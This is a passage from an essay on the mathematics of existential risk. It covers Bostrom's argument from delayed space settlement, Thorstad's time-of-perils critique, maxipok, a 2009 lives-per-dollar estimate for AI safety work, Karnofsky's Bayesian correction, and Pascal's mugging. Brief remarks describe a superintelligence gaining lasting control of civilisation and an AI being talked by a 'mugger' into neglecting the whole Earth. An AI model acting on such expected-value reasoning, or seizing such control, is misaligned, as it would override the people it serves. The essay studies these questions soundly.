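If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement by a century means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29.

These would be simulated people, and someone who doubts that a simulated brain would feel anything can reject the figure. Bostrom therefore gave a lower bound for biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would mean over 10^13 fewer lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today.

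Nobody could fill the supercluster soon, since even light takes over a hundred million years to cross it. But if settlement starts a second later and the stars still die at the same time, the supercluster is full for one second less.

### Why safety comes first

To a utilitarian, this looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Bostrom pointed out that it ignores the chance that nobody settles space at all. Suppose settlement succeeds with probability p and would then produce the same value every year for T years. A delay of t years is worth accepting for one more percentage point of safety if

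(p + 0.01)(T − t) > pT, or equivalently t < 0.01T/(p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume a lifespan of one billion years, and extra safety raises the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent, the longest acceptable delay is 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. If the chance rises from 50 to 51 per cent instead, the limit is nearly 20 million years. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

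Counting lives gives the same answer. Ten million years are 100,000 centuries, so at 10^38 lives a century the delay would mean 10^43 fewer lives. That is also 1 per cent of the 10^45 lives that the whole billion years would hold. A sceptic who replaced 10^38 with a much smaller number would still get ten million years, because the number appears on both sides. The conclusion depends on how long galaxies last compared with the delays people can cause, which Bostrom thought were years or decades. A ten-year delay is one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so a utilitarian should accept it for an equally small gain in safety. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four."

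The figure of ten million years counts only the value lost through delay. It assumes that the gain in safety already allows for anything that might kill us during the wait. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, so waiting ten million years to gain one point of safety would not be worthwhile. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline was a reason of this kind to hurry, and Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to it. His argument rules out only hurrying to start the good future sooner.

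### The exception for people now alive

The second half of Bostrom's paper deals with a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it cuts existing lives short.

If nobody alive in 2003 lives long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction that year would have taken about 40 years from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years of life. Reducing that risk by one percentage point saves 2.4 billion years in expectation, as much as saving 60 million people who have 40 years left. Bostrom thought this made extinction a very important problem, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that outweighed all others.

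However, a singularity might happen within present lifetimes, or researchers might learn to halt ageing, and then some people now alive could live for an enormously long time. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give such breakthroughs a probability below about 1 per cent, because technological forecasts have a poor record. That record counts equally against people who expected the breakthroughs soon, as Yudkowsky did. It is a good reason not to be certain that they won't come, but we can't use it to decide whether the probability is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

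Whether a 1 per cent chance outweighs an ordinary life depends on how much value each further year adds. Bostrom noted that extra money does little for people who already have plenty, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem much happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why the value of each further gain in these should fall sharply. The table compares three assumptions about a life of a billion years.

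| How further years add value | Worth of the long life, in ordinary years | Worth of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts fully | 1 billion | 10 million years |
| The first 40 years count fully, and each doubling after that adds as much as the first 40 | About 1,000 | About 10 years |
| Nothing after the first 200 years counts | 200 | 2 years |

A person with 40 ordinary years left has more at stake in the long life than in the ordinary one only on the first assumption. A 1 per cent chance of the long life outweighs those 40 years if the long life is worth more than 4,000 ordinary years. Someone who thinks such a life would become repetitive or lose its connection to the person who began it may well value it at less than that. For someone who accepts the first assumption, one chance in a hundred thousand is also enough, which raises the doubts about tiny probabilities known as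 Pascal's mugging.

If the long lives do dominate, extinction is much worse than before, because it also destroys everyone's chance of such a life. But people who die of old age during a delay lose the same chance. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance these two dangers and, unlike other utilitarians, has a reason to want rapid progress.

The table below shows the longest delay worth accepting for a one-percentage-point gain in safety, assuming the present death rate of nearly 0.8 per cent a year. It leaves out background risk and, for people now alive, the ordinary years of life they would enjoy while waiting.

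| Rise in the chance of success | Impersonal view, future of a billion years | People now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 11% | About 91 million years | About 12 years |
| 50% to 51% | About 20 million years | About 2.5 years |
| 99% to 100% | 10 million years | About 1.3 years |

So the two kinds of utilitarian can agree about every probability and still differ by a factor of several million in how long they would wait. But even if only people now alive count, accepting a delay of a year or two for each percentage point of risk removed allows considerable caution while the risk is high and research is reducing it quickly. Bostrom returned to the case for people now alive in his 2026 paper on when to launch a superintelligence.

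### How long the future is likely to last

The lifetime of a galaxy is only an upper limit on T, because the civilisation could end sooner. The philosopher David Thorstad based a criticism on this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The paper extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and its journal version is *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023). Thorstad granted, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that we should maximise expected value. He addressed people who think both that existential risk is very high, say 20 per cent this century, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

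In the simplest version of the model, each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, this adds up to 4v, so humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, however long the universe stays habitable. At 0.1 per cent, it can expect nearly a thousand centuries' worth.

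Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a less valuable future to save. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. Cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth 50v, which is also a gain of 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only v, the value of one century.

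If we count in percentage points, as Bostrom did, high risk makes safety less valuable. A one-point reduction in risk is worth 0.01v/r, which at a risk of 20 per cent per century is 0.05v, or five years of life at the present rate. The same formula gives ten million years only if r is one in ten million per century.

We can use the same model to calculate how much delay a gain in safety justifies. Suppose we could raise the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 81 per cent, but doing so would delay space settlement. Each century of delay multiplies the chance of reaching the settled future by 1 − r, where r is now the risk in every later century.

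| Risk in each later century | Delay that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 6 years |
| 1% | About 124 years |
| 0.1% | About 1,240 years |
| One in a million | About 1.2 million years |
| One in ten million | About 12 million years |

Bostrom's figure belongs in the last row. In the first row, a gain of one percentage point justifies a delay of only about six years, even though every future person counts, because the danger continues throughout the delay. People who care only about those now alive would accept a delay of about a year and a half for the same gain.

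Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might make safety more valuable. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as this one, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v when the risk is 20 per cent and 50v when it is 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gains are 4.5v and nearly 50,000v. Growth raises the value of safety most when risk is low, so it widens the gap between optimists and pessimists. Even an action that permanently lowered the risk in every century from 20 to 18 per cent would be worth only five-ninths of a century's value.

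Bostrom did not quite have steady growth in mind, though. On his figures, the Sun's energy alone could run 10^25 minds. Suppose people reach that number in five centuries, while the risk stays at 20 per cent a century forever. They have a 33 per cent chance of getting there, and the minds can then expect to last four centuries, which gives about 10^25 expected lives. Raising this century's chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent adds more than 10^23 lives to that total. Safety would therefore be astronomically valuable even though the future was short. The table of delays would not change, because the number of lives cancels out. Persistent danger therefore weakens Bostrom's case for patience more than his case for safety.

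In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines the size of the future population, leaving out digital minds. He objects to multiplying the number of people a region could hold by the number of centuries it will last. Most demographers expect the world population to peak this century and then shrink. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. The projection assumes biological humans who go on living much as we do, and a singularity would probably make it wrong. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that people will fill the space available to them.

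Even if humanity expands quickly through space, the case for spending money on its survival depends on a fairly low risk of extinction. Thorstad takes a model by Christian Tarsney in which people begin to settle the stars within a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. The first is certain to provide 10,000 years of healthy life, and the second makes humanity slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. The second is better if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad assumes that each colony grows for a thousand years before it sends out the next, that limit falls to about 0.15 per cent.

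Thorstad also criticises a claim Bostrom made in 2013 about a future of 10^16 lives, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years. Bostrom wrote that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is correct, but it treats the risk over all ten million centuries as one risk that people today could reduce. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century must be no more than about two in a million. Thorstad calls the claim misleading because an apparently tiny change in the total risk may require an enormous change in the risk per century.

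Thorstad's remaining complaint is that estimates for one danger often leave out the others. In one of their models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a biosecurity programme costing 250 billion dollars would save a year of life for between 13 cents and 5 dollars. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad includes a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, and assumes the programme reduces only this century's biological risk, the cost per year of life rises to between 250 and 1,000 dollars.

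### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a dangerous period after they invent powerful technology, and that those that learn to control it come out safe. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is right, surviving the next century or two could secure a very long future.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries at a risk of r each, after which the risk drops to a lower level, s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

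fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than v. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth, and it can be very large. This is what Thorstad's formula gives for cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
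|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Both conditions have to hold. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, almost nobody reaches safety, so it hardly matters how good safety would be. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should take every precaution, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and may as well enjoy the time left.

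If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 80,000 centuries, or eight million years, which is close to Bostrom's figure. Defenders of his argument therefore need evidence that the risk will soon fall about two-million-fold. Past survival isn't enough, because our species has existed for only about 3,000 centuries, far too few to show that the risk is as low as one in ten million, and the dangers that worry people most are new. Defenders would need a convincing account of what will lower the risk and keep it low.

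Thorstad considers three such accounts. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or how much it would help. He grants that countries would care more about threats to everybody if they united, but estimates that this could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed economic argument. In his model, consumption raises existential risk, while work on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so a rational society moves more of its workers into safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. A contributor to the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought, but had not checked, that this result depends mainly on safety research reducing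 risk exponentially and fast enough. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption is the main source of danger. Engineered diseases and rogue AI come from new technology, and safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Countries also spend less on safety than a rational world would, since each would rather leave the cost to the others.

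The third account is space settlement, which would protect humanity from a disaster on one planet. Ord puts the natural risks for the next century, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at one in ten thousand, but the total risk at one in six, so most of the danger comes from people. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be safer, but they would take millennia to build, and if the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving a single millennium. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) agrees that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough and that long-term survival probably requires "a real game-changer".

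For writers on the singularity, superintelligence is the obvious game-changer. Thorstad mentions that AI could put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk, but he leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many further questions. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe how such control might last. Digital agents could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals had not changed. Star systems might also be so hard to attack that whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

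That would end the time of perils, but only if the singularity goes well. The most dangerous step is also the one that is supposed to bring safety, so taking it carefully, as Bostrom recommends, would be worth a great deal. In the meantime, though, the dangers that the superintelligence is meant to remove would continue.

His defenders don't have to be confident about any of this. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is one in ten million, that possibility alone makes a percentage point of safety worth 800 centuries. Thorstad's low values therefore hold only if it is nearly certain that the risk will stay high. But if the chance is one in a million, the same possibility adds only about eight years.

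### An OK outcome and a good one

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had already proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this rule "maxipok" and distinguished it from choosing the action with the best worst case. Since no action can rule out extinction, choosing by the worst case would imply that we should enjoy ourselves as though there were no tomorrow.

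Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, because people have moral aims besides preventing disaster. He also wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if many plausible futures fall in between.

MacAskill and Assadi think there are many in between. They imagine a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If the present course has a 99 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 100, its expected value is 99. The expected value under the world government is 95. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because the rule takes only the reduction in risk into account.

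Bostrom expected few futures in between because many reasonably good civilisations might improve over time until they came close to the best one possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. Groups with different values might also divide space among themselves, so that some used their share well and others badly.

Another defence of maxipok is that value has an upper limit, which most futures without a disaster would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a peaceful world of a hundred billion very happy people, and say that by their own common-sense intuitions no future is good enough to justify giving up that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of it and a 99.9 per cent risk of extinction. By the break-even formula, this implies that no future is worth a thousand times as much as that world. They reply that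 a limit on good things doesn't stop some groups from producing bad ones, which could leave the total anywhere below the limit. Such a limit would also undermine Bostrom's argument from 10^38 lives, since most of those lives would add almost no value.

One reader of the forum post *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) objected that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, who never claimed it was more than a rule of thumb. But a superintelligence able to keep civilisation safe for ten million centuries could also lock in civilisation's values and institutions for that long. Suppose a hasty launch had a 90 per cent chance of an OK future half as good as the best, and a different design had an 80 per cent chance of the best. Maxipok would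 favour the hasty launch, although its expected value is 45 per cent of the best future's value, compared with 80 per cent for the other design.

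## "Eight lives per dollar": a charity's estimate and Karnofsky's objection

Bostrom told utilitarians to put safety first, but he didn't say how much safety a donation could buy. In 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, presented an estimate of about eight lives saved per dollar at the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, later estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation saved a life for about $1,600 by handing out bed nets, so Salamon's figure implied nearly 13,000 times as many lives per dollar. In 2011 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that donors shouldn't take such figures literally.

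### From four probabilities to a price

In the conference's opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon argued that an AI would probably destroy us unless its designers chose its goals with great care. Yudkowsky argued the same by then. Salamon thought that choosing the goals well was difficult but possible.

In her closing talk, she put numbers on these claims. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a forum post responding to the talk, lists four inputs.

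| Input | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People eventually build AI, without dying out first | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 64% |
| We manage to create safeguards | 40% | 26% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% | 7.7% |

Salamon gave the result as 7 per cent. With 7 billion people alive, the unrounded figure comes to about 540 million lives in expectation.

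The 7 per cent is the chance that current work prevents AI from killing everybody when it otherwise would have. The New Atlantis (2009), in a sceptical report from the conference, guessed that it was the chance of AI ending the world. On Salamon's inputs, that chance is 64 per cent without safeguards and 38 per cent after allowing for the possibility that people create them.

Salamon divided the number of lives by the amount of work and got about 800 lives per half-day of work, or per $100. For 540 million lives, those rates imply a total cost of about $67 million, at eight lives per dollar, or some 1,300 years of full-time work. The two totals agree if a year of work costs about $50,000.

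She counted only people now alive. The same calculation with Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 people who could yet live on Earth gives 11 million lives per dollar, so her figure is low by the standards of the impersonal view.

Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She recommended rough calculations as a way to find out whether a question might matter enough to study more carefully. But she said she had discussed the estimate with many people and the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might be ten times lower if AI improved gradually rather than suddenly.

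Writing down the inputs lets us see how the result changes if they are wrong, so the forum reader who called a statement such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content" was too harsh. If all four inputs are twice as high as they should be, the result falls by a factor of 16, to one life for every two dollars. If all four are ten times too high, it falls by a factor of 10,000, to one life per $1,250, which is still slightly better than bed nets. The conclusion can therefore hold despite large mistakes in the probabilities, but it is more vulnerable to mistakes about what a donation does.

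### What an extra donation does

Salamon's estimate is an average over all the dollars spent, but a donor needs to know what one more dollar would add. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, the institute was spending around $500,000 a year, including $226,000 on four full-time salaries and about $15,000 a month on a fellowship programme. At eight lives per dollar, doubling that budget for a year would save 4 million lives in expectation, equivalent to a 1-in-1,750 chance of preventing human extinction.

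The claim sounds less outlandish when expressed as a probability of averting extinction. When the institute appealed for donations in 2011, one reader wrote that eight lives per dollar was probably wrong simply because it was so high. Another calculated that it implied roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of averting extinction. He didn't find this obviously crazy, though it was more than he would grant an organisation merely for claiming to reduce the risk. The estimate is large mostly because 7 billion lives are at stake. To save as many lives per dollar as bed nets, the extra $500,000 would need only a 1-in-22-million chance of preventing extinction.

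It is hard to say whether the institute met even that standard, because nobody had a way to measure its effect. GiveWell (2011) also published a conversation from May in which Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, whether the institute had produced papers or tools that were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, and said that it had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention. That achievement may have been very valuable, but it is weak support for a 30 per cent chance that current work saves the world. Because the institute had already pointed out the problem, it is also weak evidence of what the next donation would do.

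*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* proposes a more specific way for money to help. Some AI researchers already take safety seriously, and others would do so only after a friend spent years persuading them. Many are somewhere in between, and good papers in the journals they read might convince them. Those papers didn't exist, and nobody, including the Singularity Institute, had the staff, expertise and money to write many of them. A donor can therefore ask how much a paper costs, how many researchers it convinces, and how much safer each convinced researcher makes the world. The first two can be checked, though the third is still guesswork.

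A larger donation makes the difficulty easier to see. By 2015 Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers working on the risks of AI. At Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, this gift would save 80 million lives in expectation and lower the chance of extinction by more than one percentage point. Some donors may believe that, but others will find that they had accepted the estimate only because a single dollar is so small.

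Money could also do harm, and none of the four inputs accounts for that. The forum post distinguishes "clean" AI, whose designers can prove how it will behave, from "messy" AI, which develops partly by experiment. Its writer gave clean AI a 20 per cent chance of being the route that works and messy AI 60 per cent, and thought the institute was preparing only for clean AI. If Salamon's figures hold in the clean case, the institute's work has a 1.5 per cent chance of saving everybody. But its influence might also discourage people from studying how to make messy AI safe. If that lowered the chance of survival in the messy case by just over two and a half percentage points, the harm would cancel the benefit.

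Another reader answered that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra researcher would probably add more on the clean side. The writer replied that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI friendly. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, gave its view in a conversation transcribed in October 2013 by Open Philanthropy (2013), the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He compared safe AI to autopilot software, which engineers have to design differently from the start if they want guarantees about how it will behave. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge", so he expected developers in a hurry to build something messy. The value of the institute's work therefore depended on whether anyone would choose the slower route.

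### Karnofsky's adjustment

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Karnofsky argued against donating on the basis of a rough estimate alone. A donor who hears that a charity saves eight lives per dollar should combine that estimate with what they already know about charities. The less reliable the estimate, the less it should change the donor's mind.

This is necessary even if the estimate is honest and as likely to be too low as too high. If 1,000 charities each do 1 unit of good per dollar, and an analyst's estimates are typically off by 1,000 units in either direction, the highest estimate will be around 3,200 units. A donor who always gives to the charity with the highest estimate is then mostly selecting for the analyst's errors, since the charities are all equally good.

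Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the correction. The donor's beliefs before seeing the estimate are called the prior. Suppose these follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and the error in the estimate x also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of e. The corrected estimate is then the average of m and x, weighted by their precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

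corrected estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Let the prior have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and let a new charity's estimate be 1,000, with an error of 1,000. The prior has a precision of 1 and the estimate a precision of one-millionth, so the corrected figure is

(1 + 0.001) ÷ 1.000001 ≈ 1.001.

A claim that the charity is a thousand times better than average has raised the donor's expectation by a tenth of one per cent.

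Larger estimates raise the donor's expectation even less if their errors grow with them. When the error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 2.4 raises the expectation to about 1.2, the maximum possible. An estimate of 1,000 raises it to 1.001, and an estimate of a million to 1.000001. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate, and it offers a way to resist Pascal's mugging, in which someone makes an unlikely promise so large that its expected value still looks enormous.

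There was good reason to expect large errors in charity estimates. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer claimed that $200 could save a life, and many people repeated the figure. GiveWell's later estimate for bed nets was $1,600, eight times higher, and GiveWell expected it to rise further, which it did. Researchers have tested bed nets in field trials and can count how many children die with and without them, but nobody could count anything comparable for Salamon's estimate.

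### The shape of the prior

The formula corrects so strongly because a bell curve has thin tails, which make extreme values almost impossible. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, the probability that a charity is ten times better than average is about one in 10^19, yet few people would be astonished to find one. If bed nets are the average, Salamon's figure implies a charity 12,800 times better than average, and the odds against that are a number with more than 35 million digits. A donor with this prior has practically ruled the claim out before hearing any evidence. To persuade the donor that the institute was even ten times better than bed nets, Salamon would have had to know her figure to within about 0.3 per cent.

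Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values are rare, but far less rare than under a bell curve. As a crude example, a donor might think that 999 charities in 1,000 are worth 1 unit per dollar and the remaining one is worth 1,000. The table compares this donor with the donor who assumes a bell curve, after both have seen an estimate of 1,000.

| Error in the estimate | Corrected value, bell-curve prior | Corrected value, prior with rare exceptions |
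|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 1.004 | 8.3 |
| 250 | 1.016 | 746 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 1,000 |

With an error of 250, one donor thinks the charity is hardly better than average and the other thinks it is probably exceptional. They have seen the same evidence and disagree only because they started with different beliefs.

Karnofsky's warning still holds in the top row, where the estimate is so vague that it adds only 0.6 units to the second donor's expectation. That donor already expected about 2 units, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of 1,000 units is worth 1 unit by itself. So even with a fat tail, a donor should largely accept a large estimate only if fairly good evidence supports it. The fat tail also creates a new problem, because if the rare exception were worth a million units instead of 1,000, the donor would expect about 1,000 units from a charity picked at random, before seeing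 any estimate.

For a figure like Salamon's, it is more natural to think in multiples. She multiplied four probabilities together, so mistakes in them multiply too, and the answer is more likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred than by a fixed number of lives. Suppose a donor's prior is a bell curve on this scale, centred on one life per $1,600, with each standard deviation a factor of ten. If Salamon's estimate could easily be off by a factor of 100, the corrected middle estimate is one life per $240. If it could easily be off by a factor of only ten, the corrected figure is one life per $14. Both are a long way from eight lives per dollar, but they would still make the institute a better choice than bed nets. (The averages are higher than these middle estimates, since the best cases are so good.)

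The donor also has to decide what the prior is about. A donor who compares the institute with other charities will find eight lives per dollar incredible, because no charity has ever done anything like it. The same claim, stated as a 1 in 1,750 chance, may seem too optimistic but not incredible to a donor who asks how likely a small group of researchers is to affect a disaster that threatens everybody. No formula determines which comparison is right. Past charities are a poor guide to work on extinction, since none of them can have a record of preventing it. The second comparison has much the same problem, because there are no records of small groups preventing extinction either.

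### What the institute's staff said later, and what Karnofsky did

Karnofsky criticised the institute itself in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The eight-lives figure kept circulating, and in 2013 a critic publicised it as the number of lives saved per dollar given to the institute. Some readers thought this unfair, because Salamon had been estimating the value of work towards a good singularity in general and the institute pursued only one approach. They were partly right, since the arithmetic contains nothing specific to the institute. But according to The New Atlantis, she ended the talk by saying that people should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute, so her audience could reasonably have applied the estimate to the institute.

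Muehlhauser defended Salamon by pointing to the warnings she had given, but said he definitely disagreed that the estimate was robust. Salamon agreed. She wrote that the question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, that her estimate of what a donation could achieve was lower though still high, and that she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust. She thus gave up the claim of robustness, which Karnofsky's adjustment damages most. A rough sum can still be used as she first recommended, to decide what to look into.

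The adjustment doesn't affect that use. In the table, the donor who believes in rare exceptions gains little from an estimate with an error of 1,000, but could learn a great deal by reducing the error to 250. The investigation would usually find that the charity isn't exceptional, since the chance that it is remains only about 1 in 600 after the first estimate. Investigating is worthwhile if it is cheap and the donor has a lot of money to give, but someone with $50 to spare would do better to let somebody else do it.

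GiveWell directed a lot of donors' money, and its staff kept looking into AI. In January 2014, in a conversation about existential risk that Open Philanthropy (2014) transcribed, Karnofsky drew a rough chart of human living standards and power over the environment for Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The line stayed flat for a long time and then rose sharply. That shape is a problem for anyone with a thin-tailed prior, because a bell curve fitted to the flat part would have all but ruled out the rise.

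GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) examined the subject as a possible cause for donors, after several years of informal discussions and extensive reading. Apart from Musk's gift, GiveWell found a few small organisations working on the problem. The Singularity Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Salamon's four inputs did not include how much work others were already doing, which greatly affects what an extra dollar can do. A million dollars goes further in a field that spends $2 million a year than in one that spends $2 billion, provided there are competent people to hire.

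Karnofsky later came to treat the risk from AI as a priority. This is compatible with his adjustment, which limits how far a donor should trust a rough estimate but doesn't imply that the cause is unimportant. A donor who rejected eight lives per dollar in 2011 could consistently give to the same cause a few years later, if better evidence had made the estimate less uncertain or given the donor a reason to widen the prior. The donation would still have been a good one if Salamon's figure had been too high by a factor of nearly 2,000 and the true figure was one life per $240.

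## Pascal's mugging and the problem of tiny probabilities

Karnofsky's adjustment helps a donor judge how far to trust a rough estimate. It is less useful to someone who accepts that the chance of success is tiny but finds that the possible benefit is large enough to outweigh it. Bostrom's figure for the Virgo Supercluster was 10^38 lives a century. A 10^−20 chance of affecting that many lives is worth 10^18 lives in expectation, while saving a billion people for certain is worth only 10^9. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore take the gamble instead of saving the billion, even though the gamble will almost certainly save nobody.

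The problem resembles an argument by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who held that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

### The mugger's offer

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) showed that the same trouble can arise without infinite rewards. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is larger still.

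The story is absurd, so it should get a very low probability. But Yudkowsky was considering a mind that follows Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Such a mind halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can calculate 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming such a huge number lowers the probability of the stranger's story only slightly. Even if that probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give an enormous number.

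A person would dismiss the stranger's threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI might calculate the expected value and neglect the whole Earth for the sake of the people the stranger threatened to kill. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars, though he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the reasoning.

Some readers replied that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if you paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly. Suppose the chance of a massacre is 10^−30 if you refuse and one part in a million lower if you pay. The difference is only 10^−36, but multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 it still outweighs everything else. Another reader pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which is enough to create such a difference.

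Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to come back the next day with 2,000 times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal refuses. He thinks there is perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would keep a modest promise, but he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can add any finite number of happy days to Pascal's life.

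Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. He values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day, and values each additional happy day equally. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days, while the money in the wallet is worth one. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and gives him the wallet.

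### Doubting bigger promises more

Pascal began to answer the mugger when he refused the 20,000 livres. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) replied to Bostrom that our confidence in a promise should fall as the promised amount rises. If each tenfold increase makes the promise at most a tenth as credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. For an offer of 10^18 days, Pascal's probability would be 10^−18 and his expected gain one day, which only makes up for losing the wallet.

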